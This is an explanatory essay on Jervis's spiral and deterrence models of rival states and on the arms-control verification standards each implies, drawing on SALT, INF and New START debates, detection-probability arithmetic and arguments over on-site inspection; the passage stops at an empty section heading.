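# Spiral and deterrence models of rival intent, and the standard of verification each implies

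## The two models of a rival, and what a standard of verification is

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts in international relations of why a rival state arms and how it will respond to pressure. In the spiral model, the rival mainly seeks security, so threats and build-ups frighten it and produce the hostility they were meant to stop. In the deterrence model, the rival is an opportunist, so concessions and weak enforcement encourage it to take more. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out both models in 1976, in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. The distinction matters for arms control because a government about to sign a weapons limit has to decide how likely it must be to catch a violation, and how soon. Its view of the rival usually influences that decision.

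Suppose two states have agreed to cap their missile forces and declare every missile plant. In a satellite photograph, one of them finds a large guarded building that the other never declared. An official who holds the spiral model may see a frightened government that doubts the agreement will last and is keeping something in reserve. An official who holds the deterrence model sees a state that is testing how much it can get away with and will build a second plant if nobody objects to the first. The photograph doesn't show which official is right. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) compared this problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close by and a basketball farther off can cast the same pattern on the retina. Jervis thought such cases were rare in vision but frequent in international politics.

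### The security dilemma

Both readings are possible because of the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states seldom have such harmless options. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet of that size could also stop German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the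 British often overlooked how much their own fleet could do to Germany, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis used two simple games to separate the problems that follow. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but any one can run off after a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. A state with these preferences most wants both sides to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed alone, its third is for both sides to be armed, and its last is to be disarmed alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the first two choices, so the state most wants to stay armed while the other side disarms.

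These two orderings closely match two kinds of rival. A security-seeker, which would keep an agreement if it were confident that the other side keeps it too, has the preferences of the Stag Hunt. An opportunist, which would break an agreement whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A security-seeker may also cheat if it doubts its partner, for example by building an undeclared plant, just as a hunter who doubts the others will go after the rabbit even though he prefers the stag. So even a proven violation does not show which kind of state committed it.

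In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state suffers when it keeps a bargain that the other side breaks. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and then stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then. The same violation can therefore be tolerable to one signatory and ruinous to another, whatever either believes about the cheater's motives.

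### How each model explains war, and what it prescribes

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, tied each model to a world war. In the spiral model, which resembles the First World War as many people remember it, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could bridge their differences. In the deterrence model, which resembles the Second, an aggressor underestimates the willingness of powers satisfied with the status quo to fight, partly because their offers of compromise look like weakness. Jervis warned that neither war fits its model well. Hitler would have fought even with a correct view of his opponents, and historians still argue over how far the governments of 1914 misjudged one another.

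MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout that condenses Jervis's chapter for students, explains the mechanics most clearly. A spiral begins when one state punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The target, angry or afraid, widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries with minor differences can end up at war this way. The deterrence model begins with a concession. The rival infers that its threats produced the concession, so it makes more demands, backed by more threats. When the conceding state finally decides to stand firm, the rival does not believe the warning and goes too far. This sequence requires two errors, first the appeaser's and then the rival's, while the spiral requires only one.

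Conciliation is the safer course in the spiral model, and firmness is safer in the deterrence model. The MIT handout distinguishes four situations: rewards and threats may both work, both may fail, rewards may work while threats make matters worse, or threats may work while rewards make matters worse. Only in the last two does a wrong guess about the rival turn a reasonable policy into a damaging one. In the case of the undeclared building, public accusation and sanctions may persuade a frightened government that it was right to hide something and should hide the next thing better. A quiet inquiry with no penalty may persuade an opportunist that it can build the next plant without penalty too.

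Each model also includes a claim about what the rival believes. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (1992) listed the deterrence model's assumptions. In this model, the adversary is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defender. It knows that the defender has no aggressive intentions toward it, and it reads concessions as weakness. It also takes a retreat on one issue as a sign of how the defender will behave on others. Glaser pointed out that general deterrence theory requires very few of these assumptions, although people often confuse it with the deterrence model.

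The deterrence model depends heavily on the claim that the rival knows it has nothing to fear. Jervis's example is a remark by Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, describing the senator's views. Perle said that if the United States was in doubt about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because the build-up would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was peaceful. This reasoning is sound if the build-up could not frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. In the spiral model it could, and the harm would then be much greater than the wasted money.

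Jervis thought that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. One reason he gave, in *Deterrence and Perception*, is that leaders with peaceful aims generally assume that others can see this. He based his view on historical cases, but conceded that because historians prefer to study conflicts, nobody knows much about how accurately states perceive each other when they get along.

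Some spirals, however, involve no mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of teaching notes, Stephen Van Evera complained that Jervis had never specified what a spiral consists of, and he distinguished spirals by their causes. Sometimes a state knows that its defenses threaten a neighbor but sees no other way to protect itself. Van Evera calls this a tragedy, a security dilemma in which both sides see the situation clearly. The other spirals are blunders. A government may wrongly believe that threats generally make other states compliant, as Kaiser Wilhelm II did, or it may fail to see what the other side regards as vital. In 1950, for example, American leaders failed to see that China could not accept US troops near the Yalu River, on its border with Korea. Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral model" for blunders. Better information about a rival can correct a blunder but does little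 to resolve a tragedy.

### A dispute about a particular rival

From the beginning, Jervis refused to treat the models as rival theories and ask which is true. The 1968 article traced the quarrel between spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence to "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions", and explicitly not to different values, methods or general views of international relations. Many years later, in a conversation with the historian Francis Gavin (Jervis and Gavin (2019), *An Interview with Robert Jervis*), Jervis recalled where the idea came from. Around 1964, he heard the strategist Thomas Schelling and Anatol Rapoport, a critic of deterrence theory, give public talks at a conference in Berkeley. He concluded that they agreed about how the world works in general but disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond to threats or conciliation.

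If that is right, a person can consistently apply the spiral model to one country and the deterrence model to another, and evidence about the first country is little help in judging the second. It also means that escalation alone doesn't show which model fits. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s as each responded to the other's moves, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis denied that this was a case for the spiral model, because the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan have it. Jervis eventually reached a similar conclusion about the Cold War, the case that had started the debate. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recounts with some astonishment that the scholar most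 closely associated with the security dilemma came to argue that it had not caused the Cold War.

### States that are both greedy and insecure

Glaser accepted the two models but objected that they leave out some of the states a government is likely to face. They don't separate two features of a rival, insecurity and greed, which is Glaser's word for a wish to expand beyond what security requires. The rival in the deterrence model is greedy and secure, while the rival in the spiral model is insecure but not greedy. For Glaser, the most important omission is the state that is both greedy and insecure.

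Threats may restrain such a state's greed but aggravate its fear, and concessions may do the reverse. Its mixed motives also complicate the argument, sometimes made by critics of the spiral model, that Germany wanted war in 1914. Glaser replied that this is not enough to discredit the model, since Germany may have wanted war because it felt insecure. The MIT handout adds, also with imperial Germany in mind, that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, and that a policy designed for a rival that is knowingly probing for weakness may misfire against one that sincerely feels wronged.

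Both features come in degrees, so "security-seeker" and "opportunist" are best understood as the ends of a range. Most real governments presumably fall between them, and their positions may change. Glaser also noted that a government that is sure it faces a mixed rival may well adopt the same policy as one that cannot tell which pure type it faces.

### What a verification standard specifies

Jervis argued in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that states limit weapons chiefly to reduce the risk of war, so a theory of how to limit them depends on a theory of why wars happen. Verification connects the two theories. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Instruments and inspectors supply data, analysts interpret it, and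 political leaders judge whether it amounts to a violation. The report states that no treaty is "100% verifiable".

A standard of verification lays down how much uncertainty a government will accept. To be complete it has to answer four questions:

- Which violation must monitoring find? A single spare missile in a shed and two hundred missiles ready to fire are both violations, and the second is far easier to detect.
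- With what detection probability, that is, with what chance of discovering that violation by a given time?
- By when? Timely detection means discovery early enough for the other side to respond before the violation pays off.
- With what false alarm rate, the chance that monitoring reports a violation when there is none?

The debate over SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, offers a worked example. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by two Ohio State University researchers who favored the treaty, considered a secret Soviet program to build a new missile. After the research phase, which outsiders can hardly observe, the program would have to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each of these four stages, the chance of missing them all would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or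 about 0.06, so the chance of detecting the program would be about 0.94.

That figure is for the whole life of the program. By the end of testing it is only 0.75, which is the relevant figure if the United States needed to know by then in order to respond. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that hiding one stage doesn't make it easier to hide the next. A state that has deceived the satellites during development may have found a method that will keep working. In the extreme case, where hiding one stage guarantees hiding them all, the chance of escaping detection stays at 0.5. The paper puts the real American chance of detection well above even, and it predicts ample warning because a major program takes at least ten years.

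False alarms accumulate in the same way. If monitoring wrongly flagged an innocent program one time in twenty at each stage, an innocent state would face at least one mistaken charge in about 19 percent of cases. In 1975, for example, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of trying to blind US satellites with an energy beam, but later determined that the source was large gas fires along broken pipelines. A government can catch more violations by acting on thinner evidence, but it will then accuse more innocent states. The Mershon paper allows for action on mere suspicion, because the first step would be to put a question to Moscow, and the answer would be evidence. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a question than if it leads to withdrawal from the treaty.

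### Watching from outside and inspecting on the ground

Governments collect the data in two ways. One is through national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening equipment. These work from outside the other country's territory, and the state would operate them with or without a treaty. According to the Mershon paper, American satellites of the late 1970s could approach a resolution of six inches to a foot from a height of 100 miles. Infrared sensors worked at night, though with about a tenth of the sharpness, and radar worked through cloud. Ordinary cameras could not photograph what was under a roof, but heat and other traces revealed some of the activity there.

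On-site inspection puts people or sensors inside the other country, but only where a treaty provides for it. Inspectors can go inside a building that a photograph shows only from the outside. They may also see things unrelated to the treaty, so host governments have often resisted inspections.

The available means of verification have shaped what treaties limit. SALT I (1972) capped launchers but not warheads, partly because of the limits of monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Satellites could count silos, but counting the warheads on a missile would have required on-site inspection, which Moscow refused to allow, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* noted in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to allow extensive inspection on US and Soviet soil. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors could check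 at short notice how many warheads a deployed missile carried.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

In the 1970s, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations negotiated the SALT agreements under a standard called adequate verification. It required high confidence that the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The Mershon definition was based on deterrence and required a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. Neither definition required knowing everything. The New York Times reported in April 1979 that, after the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran, Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, told reporters it would take about a year to regain enough capability to verify SALT II adequately, which he distinguished from regaining the full intelligence capability. What was already in place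 also influenced what counted as adequate. A declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites, traces the measures of 1972 and 1974 largely to experience in the late 1960s.

The Reagan administration replaced this standard with effective verification. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union might break provisions even when the breach posed no military danger, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. The new standard therefore covered smaller violations too and gave more weight to on-site inspection.

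Neither standard fully answers the four questions. They differ mainly on which violations matter. Neither attaches a number to "high confidence", so two officials could both insist on it while one meant 0.6 and the other 0.95. Neither mentions false alarms. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on the degree to which an agreement can be verified, but does not specify what degree is enough.

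The gap between the two standards also narrowed when an administration had to defend its own treaty. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told senators in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed. The same could have been said of SALT. By 2011 the Congressional Research Service explained "effectively verifiable" as confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, which is almost word for word the 1970s definition of "adequate".

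## The case for near-certain detection

People who see the rival as an opportunist can accept most of the 1970s definition of "adequate" verification, but they object to the words "militarily significant" because they expect the rival to test them with small violations first. The argument for a stricter standard has changed little since the 1960s, although its proponents disagree about whether any standard would be strict enough.

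### How an opportunist uses a treaty

In this view, an opportunist signs an arms limit to gain from the other side's restraint. Dodge (2026), in the National Institute for Public Policy paper *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that hostile governments use treaties to hold back the American programs they fear most, and ignore limits that become inconvenient. One of the main examples is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, after which the United States cut back its missile defense work while the Soviet Union kept modernizing its own defenses and expanded its offensive forces. Much of that expansion was legal because SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, so better monitoring would not have stopped it.

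Once it has signed, the opportunist looks for a place to cheat where nobody is watching. The Heritage Foundation complained in 1987 that American intelligence concentrated on a few important sites in the Soviet Union. Analysts would notice new activity at a known test range immediately, but might miss it for months in a remote area, as they missed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk for about a year and a half. Inspectors who visit only declared plants don't close this gap. Suppose a country has ten regions, and monitors would find a hidden plant with probability 0.95 in nine of them and 0.2 in the tenth. The average is about 0.88, but an opportunist that knows where the satellites look will build in the tenth, where the probability is 0.2.

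A violator also benefits if nobody else knows how many weapons it started with. Heritage imagined that Moscow accepted an American estimate of 440 launchers for its SS-20 missile when it really had 800. If the two sides agreed to cut by half, the West would expect 220 to remain, but Heritage calculated that Moscow would have 400. If Moscow instead scrapped only the 220 launchers that the West expected it to scrap, it would keep 580. Reason's *Trust But Verify* raised the same difficulty about the INF Treaty, which covered mobile missiles that were hard to find. A total ban helps, because any missile found is a violation.

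The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1985 book *Verification* describes a "legalistic" school in Washington, which feared that a government that overlooked small breaches would lose credibility when it objected to large ones. Dodge's best illustration of small breaches comes from the German navy. Germany declared the heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper* at 10,000 tons and built it at 14,475, and declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it at 41,700, about 19 percent over. At the *Bismarck*'s rate, five ships have roughly the declared tonnage of six. When questions arose about the *Bismarck*, a British naval planner who had helped negotiate the Anglo-German naval agreement replied that the main safeguard "lies in the good faith of the signatories".

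Dodge follows the historian Barton Whaley, who thought that the weak response to German violations encouraged bolder ones. The order of events fits this view, although Hitler's plans can hardly have depended on how the Admiralty reacted to a cruiser over the treaty tonnage limit.

The last step in the argument is that an unverifiable agreement restrains only the United States, because American society is open and Soviet society is closed. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that Moscow could learn a great deal about American compliance from newspapers and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on Soviet programs. Dodge adds that the separation of powers makes deliberate, secret cheating by the United States nearly impossible. Americans also tend to observe the spirit of an agreement as well as its text. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the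 Problems of Verification* found little sign in 1978 that the Soviet Union felt bound by that spirit unless it was useful.

SIPRI thought this school exaggerated the problem of Soviet secrecy, and quoted a former CIA director, William Colby, who said American intelligence had managed to penetrate it. But if the asymmetry is as large as Heritage and Dodge believe, it follows fairly directly that monitoring has to catch small violations as well as large ones, and cover remote places nearly as well as known bases.

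### "After Detection—What?"

Fred Iklé (1960), then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that even very good monitoring might not be enough, because the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh the gain. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Iklé later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and served as Reagan's under secretary of defense for policy.

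*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) gives a full account of the argument. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured state might be unwilling to sacrifice other policies to sustain them. He therefore thought sanctions needed military measures to back them up. "Restorative" measures would return the military balance to where it would have been without the treaty. Punitive measures would go further, with new military spending that left the violator worse off than before.

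Iklé had little faith that restoring the balance would deter cheating on its own. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a violation is worth 10 units to the violator if nobody notices, and zero if the other side detects it and restores the balance. With a detection probability of 0.95, the violator still gains 0.5 units on average, and it expects some gain at any probability below 1. If the violator also loses 10 units as punishment when caught, cheating leaves it worse off on average even at a detection probability of 0.6. If the injured state does nothing, the violator keeps its 10 units whether or not it is caught, so the detection probability makes no difference.

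The demand for near-certain detection therefore makes most sense for someone who expects their own government to respond weakly to cheating. Distrust of the rival alone doesn't lead to it. An official who thought the Soviet Union would cheat at every opportunity, but trusted Washington to punish it severely, could accept a much lower chance of detection.

Iklé was pessimistic about how states would respond to a detected violation. Punitive measures require what he called a double sacrifice from the injured state, which must pay for more arms and risk a faster arms race. Dodge finds the same reluctance in recent cases. The State Department found Russia in violation of the INF Treaty in 2014, but the United States waited two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's commission and withdrew only in 2019. Before the Senate approved New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons,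 the department assured senators that the United States could answer Russian cheating by loading more warheads onto its missiles. Russia later refused inspections and in 2023 suspended the treaty, but the United States did not load the extra warheads. Dodge considers this weakness. He may be right, but refusing to admit inspectors doesn't prove that Russia had exceeded the limits, and a government could reasonably decide that the refusal did not yet call for more warheads.

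Opponents of arms control often cite Iklé as if his question had no answer, but Roberts objects that Iklé went on to propose "a program to deter evasion". Roberts also points out that over the next forty years the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures. Presidents and senators evidently did not think that the violations in those decades made all further agreements pointless.

### Why the Reagan administration wanted more

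Heritage's 1987 paper listed the assumptions that had justified the looser standard of the SALT years. Negotiators had supposed that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating, that cheating would be irrational because the treaties were so valuable, and that secret gains would be too small to matter. They had also equated the ability to observe weapons with the ability to detect cheating, and trusted a joint US-Soviet commission to settle complaints. Heritage thought Soviet conduct had refuted all of these assumptions.

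SIPRI reprinted two principles for the new standard from Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director. The administration would first decide which limits were strategically worth having and then devise measures to verify them, even if satellites alone were not enough. It would also seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely, as well as detecting real threats in time.

The second principle matters more for the deterrence model. Ambiguity helps an opportunist because, as Heritage observed, analysts hesitate to call something a violation without categorical proof, and photographs seldom provide it. Iklé had earlier argued that evidence of a violation must impress the public as authoritative and impartial. On-site inspection helps a government respond to a violation as well as detect it, because an inspector who has been inside the building can turn a suspicion into evidence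 the government can act on.

However, the false alarms that SIPRI expected from pursuing every small breach make later accusations less persuasive. Roberts thought this had already happened to the United States. After the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons, many of those allies doubted that Washington could handle evidence reliably.

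The administration had already softened its demands before Nitze defended the INF Treaty in the Senate. In August 1987 it stopped seeking short-notice inspections at every facility and proposed them at only a preselected handful. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, Kenneth Adelman, the outgoing arms control director, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say* why the Soviet Union would hide illegal medium-range missiles when it could legally aim longer-range ones at the same European targets. He had a good argument that a violator would gain little. It also implies that the required detection probability depends on the weapon as well as the rival.

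### Stricter inspection, or no treaty

Some holders of this view want better verification and would sign a treaty that provided it. Paula DeSutter took this position in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010), after seven years as the State Department's chief verification official. She accepted that no verification is perfect and asked whether it was good enough given the risks, which depend partly on the other party's record. An agreement with Britain would therefore need less verification than one with North Korea, Iran or Russia. She expected few Russian violations of New START, but only because she thought the treaty was so loose that Russia would have no reason to cheat.

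Bryan Smith, who had analyzed New START for the Senate intelligence committee, calls Russia a "serial violator" in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020) and proposes terms for a stricter treaty. He wanted to count each missile as carrying the number of warheads its tests showed it could carry, and to have Russia share unencrypted data from missile tests. He also wanted permanent monitors at the gates of plants that make mobile missiles, unless the treaty banned those missiles altogether. Such monitoring is cheap by military standards, as the American share of it under the INF Treaty cost $12.4 million a year.

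Smith also complained that New START allowed only ten warhead inspections a year, about 2 to 3 percent of the force, and that nobody could logically infer the total from such a sample. This is true if the standard is certainty. But if one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, ten random inspections would find at least one of them about 65 percent of the time, and twenty about 88 percent, provided that Russia could not remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived. It is harder to answer Smith's other complaint, that the treaty let each side keep spare warheads and load them quickly in a crisis. Russia could therefore prepare to break out of the limits without violating the treaty.

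Smith acknowledged that by 2020 Russia appeared to have complied with New START, but added that "we've never found anything successfully hidden". SIPRI had discussed an almost identical remark 35 years earlier and called it a tautology. The remark is a fair warning that undiscovered violations leave no trace in the record, but it cannot be evidence that such violations exist. Someone who treats it as evidence will never count any compliance record in the rival's favor. SIPRI placed people who reason this way in a separate, "metaphysical" school, because they expect monitors to prove that no cheating has occurred, which is impossible in principle.

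Others concluded that better monitoring would not solve the problem. A hawkish 1987 column in Crisis Magazine recounted, on one participant's word, a February 1984 meeting at which advisers told Reagan of repeated Soviet violations. Reagan assured one of them, Laurence Silberman, that any new treaty would be completely verifiable. Silberman replied that they had already verified the cheating, and that the question was what to do about it. Reagan repeated his assurance. The columnist wanted enforcement and was willing to support the INF Treaty on that condition. Senator Malcolm Wallop went further and regarded the quarrel over violations as a distraction from the state of American forces after two decades of arms control.

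Colin Gray, the strategist who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), stated this position in its most general form. He argued that states can agree to limit arms only when they are no longer dangerous to each other. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's paper quotes the book's joke about this: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" In a 1993 book, Gray wrote that the antagonism that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail".

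Gray's argument holds only for a rival more hostile than the opportunist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That opportunist still prefers mutual disarmament to an arms race, so it has a reason to keep a treaty if it cannot gain by cheating. Gray is right about a rival that would rather race than accept any limit on the weapons it needs for expansion. Some rivals are like this, but a rival's hostility alone doesn't show that it is one of them.

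Dodge comes close to Gray's conclusion by drawing on history. In the first years after the First World War, Britain and France could send inspectors almost anywhere in Germany. Philip Noel-Baker, a British campaigner for disarmament, later wrote that inspection had not failed there, but that nobody had the will to enforce the Treaty of Versailles after 1925. Dodge infers that technical improvements to verification cannot solve a problem caused by the rival's aims and the democracies' lack of resolve. Dodge also infers that, given how the United States has typically practiced arms control, it is "likely to be more secure without arms control treaties."

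That qualification leaves some room for agreement. Dodge wants a "red team" of official skeptics to advise every negotiation, and wants Congress to make each administration spell out the consequences of a violation before a treaty is ratified. The historical cases are also mostly failures, which makes them a poor guide to how often treaties succeed. Roberts, who doesn't play down Soviet cheating, says many states have shown a good deal of compliance with the agreements since 1961.

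### Whether a weak treaty is worse than none

The main objection to requiring near-certain detection is that a standard no monitoring system can meet will rule out agreements that would have left both sides safer. SIPRI warned in 1985 that if governments insisted on unambiguous verification, they would have to give up on banning chemical weapons or nuclear tests. Governments nonetheless concluded a chemical weapons ban in the 1990s. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, put the objection succinctly when a senator who disliked the phrase "adequately verifiable" asked how Mrs. Brown would feel if her husband told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown answered that in both cases "it would depend upon the alternative offered".

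DeSutter replies that the alternative may be better. If a government overrates its ability to verify a treaty, it will feel falsely secure and neglect other ways of dealing with the threat. The rival isn't misled in this way, because it knows whether it is cheating. Dodge supports this argument with a remark by Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate SALT and later admitted that it may have made some in Congress and the administration less willing to face the Soviet build-up.

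This is a serious reply, but it depends on whether treaties cause democracies to neglect their defenses, and Dodge's evidence for that is mixed. The United States never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so it was not relying on that treaty to restrain Germany. Yet it took no important steps to arm itself as Germany rearmed and began to seize its neighbors, which Dodge attributes partly to the Depression. Democracies can evidently neglect their defenses without a treaty to reassure them. The reply is also much weaker if a government signs a treaty and keeps its forces ready. Dodge recommends something similar, with faster production of warhead components and the ability to conduct a nuclear test within two years, but doubts that a democracy that has just celebrated a treaty will pay for them.

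## The case for detecting only violations that matter

A rival that seeks security wants monitoring mostly to assure it that the other side isn't cheating, and without that assurance it may cheat in self-defense. People who see the rival this way are generally content with the 1970s standard of adequate verification, which required detecting only militarily significant violations. They would ask the rival privately about most smaller breaches, and they think stricter demands do harm.

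In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, an Obama-era article, Nancy Gallagher traces the idea to a State Department advisory committee chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in the early 1950s. The committee wanted talks with Moscow on limiting nuclear forces, and verification that could detect major violations without demanding more openness than the Soviet Union could tolerate. In 1985, Allan Krass defended the idea much more thoroughly in SIPRI's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* He favored the "substantive" school, which judges a violation by its military effect, over the legalistic and metaphysical schools.

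### Too small to matter or too big to hide

In *The politics of verification*, the third chapter of a SIPRI book, Krass quotes Harold Brown's Senate testimony on SALT II. Brown said the Soviet Union faced a "double bind": cheating too small to detect would have no military value, and cheating large enough to be useful would be detected in time for the United States to respond. Suppose Moscow could secretly build 50 missiles but not 300, and the United States would be no worse off until there were 300. No violation would then be worth attempting. The argument fails if a state can hide enough weapons to make a military difference.

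Large forces make the double bind more plausible. Ten hidden weapons add 0.2 percent to a force of 5,000, but 20 percent to a force of 50. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, inferred in 1961 that inspection would have to increase as disarmament progressed. Krass disagreed, pointing out that arsenals had grown since 1961 and governments had demanded more verification anyway. He thought suspicion rises and falls with the level of armaments, so states that were really disarming would come to trust each other more.

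Governments have not based their demands for inspection on the number of weapons alone. But ten hidden weapons would be far more dangerous to a country with 50 than to one with 5,000, even if relations improved. The argument from military significance is therefore strongest for modest limits on large forces, such as those in SALT.

Even with large forces, this standard can produce figures that few politicians would defend. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Its proponents would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of noticing secret production greater than ten percent of the American stockpile over ten years. One percent of that stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, so the monitors might miss material for about 10,000 in a decade. Brown thought a president who accepted such a figure would probably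 end up on the front page of the New York Times. Krass could hardly imagine growth of one percent a year upsetting the strategic balance, and noted that the violator would also have to build the weapons and their delivery systems in secret.

Krass also worried that new weapons, such as cruise missiles and small mobile launchers, were becoming harder to monitor. He wrote in SIPRI's *Conclusion* that the best remedy in many cases was to ban testing, which monitors could see, before anyone deployed the weapons.

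### Deterring cheats and reassuring partners

According to Krass, verification should deter violations by making discovery a credible threat, and build confidence by showing that the parties comply. Antonia Handler Chayes, a Fletcher School professor who wrote on verification after the attacks of September 2001, drew the same distinction between would-be violators, who need deterring, and compliers, who need reassurance. She thought Cold War verification had provided some deterrence and some reassurance.

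A single monitoring system can often both detect violations and build confidence, but a government determined to miss nothing will damage confidence. Suppose analysts check 200 innocent sites and one secret missile plant every year. If they require fairly strong evidence before raising an alarm, they flag the plant with probability 0.8 and each innocent site with probability 0.01, so they raise about two false alarms a year. If they act on weaker evidence, those probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.1, and they raise about 20 false alarms a year. The share of alarms that are genuine falls from two in seven to about one in 22.

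A security-seeker with no secret plant would know that all 20 of those accusations were false, and might conclude that the other side was looking for an excuse to leave the treaty. The accusers would also grow more suspicious. Krass thought that where people already presume guilt, an ambiguous incident leaves some suspicion even after a satisfactory explanation.

He supported this with an experiment in which students each supervised two other students. The supervisor could watch one worker closely but not the other, and the experimenters arranged for both to produce the same amount. When asked which worker needed closer watching, almost all the supervisors chose the one they had already watched closely, apparently because they suspected that this worker had worked only because someone was looking. A government whose inspectors find everything in order faces a similar problem. Although it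 has other evidence about its rival, it cannot tell whether the rival would have complied without inspections.

Krass also saw a danger in too much emphasis on building confidence, which could make governments complacent and tempt a party to exploit the latitude in a treaty. He had no formula for the right balance, and he thought a change in the political climate could upset any that was reached, as when Reagan rejected a SALT compliance record that his three predecessors had found satisfactory.

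### Inspection as espionage, or as a pretext

In SIPRI's *Introduction*, Krass wrote that it is virtually impossible to design a device that monitors compliance and picks up nothing else. The clearest example is President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, under which each superpower would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory and the two would exchange blueprints of their military establishments. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights might have reassured them. But the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where the targets were. The Soviet Union, as the weaker side, had good reason to refuse even if it had no plans to attack anyone.

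Gallagher found a similar fear in China, where experts worried that revealing the number or location of their nuclear weapons might make the United States more willing to attempt a disarming first strike. Coe and Vaynman (2020) consider this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may reveal so much that it endangers the inspected state.

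A government can also ask for inspection because it expects a refusal. During the SALT I talks, President Nixon told his delegation to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, later wrote that Nixon must have known Moscow was unlikely to accept. The two sides never agreed on a ban, and both deployed such missiles. After that, a Soviet official could reasonably suspect that the next American request for inspectors was also made in the expectation of a refusal.

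Krass thought arms controllers had vastly overrated on-site inspection. He argued that no state would knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. He expected more from routine monitoring of facilities that states had declared, though he thought governments would be slow to accept even that. He was too pessimistic about the timing, since the INF Treaty put permanent monitors at the gates of missile plants only two years after he wrote.

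The last step in the argument is that intrusive demands make a frightened state more likely to cheat. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) argued that the superpowers' adversarial style of verification increased the pressure on both to seek an advantage by cheating or spying. This is plausible, but the Soviet reaction to Open Skies and the Chinese reluctance to reveal warhead numbers are weaker evidence than the argument needs, because they show states refusing transparency out of fear, not breaking a treaty.

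### Disputes about doctrine

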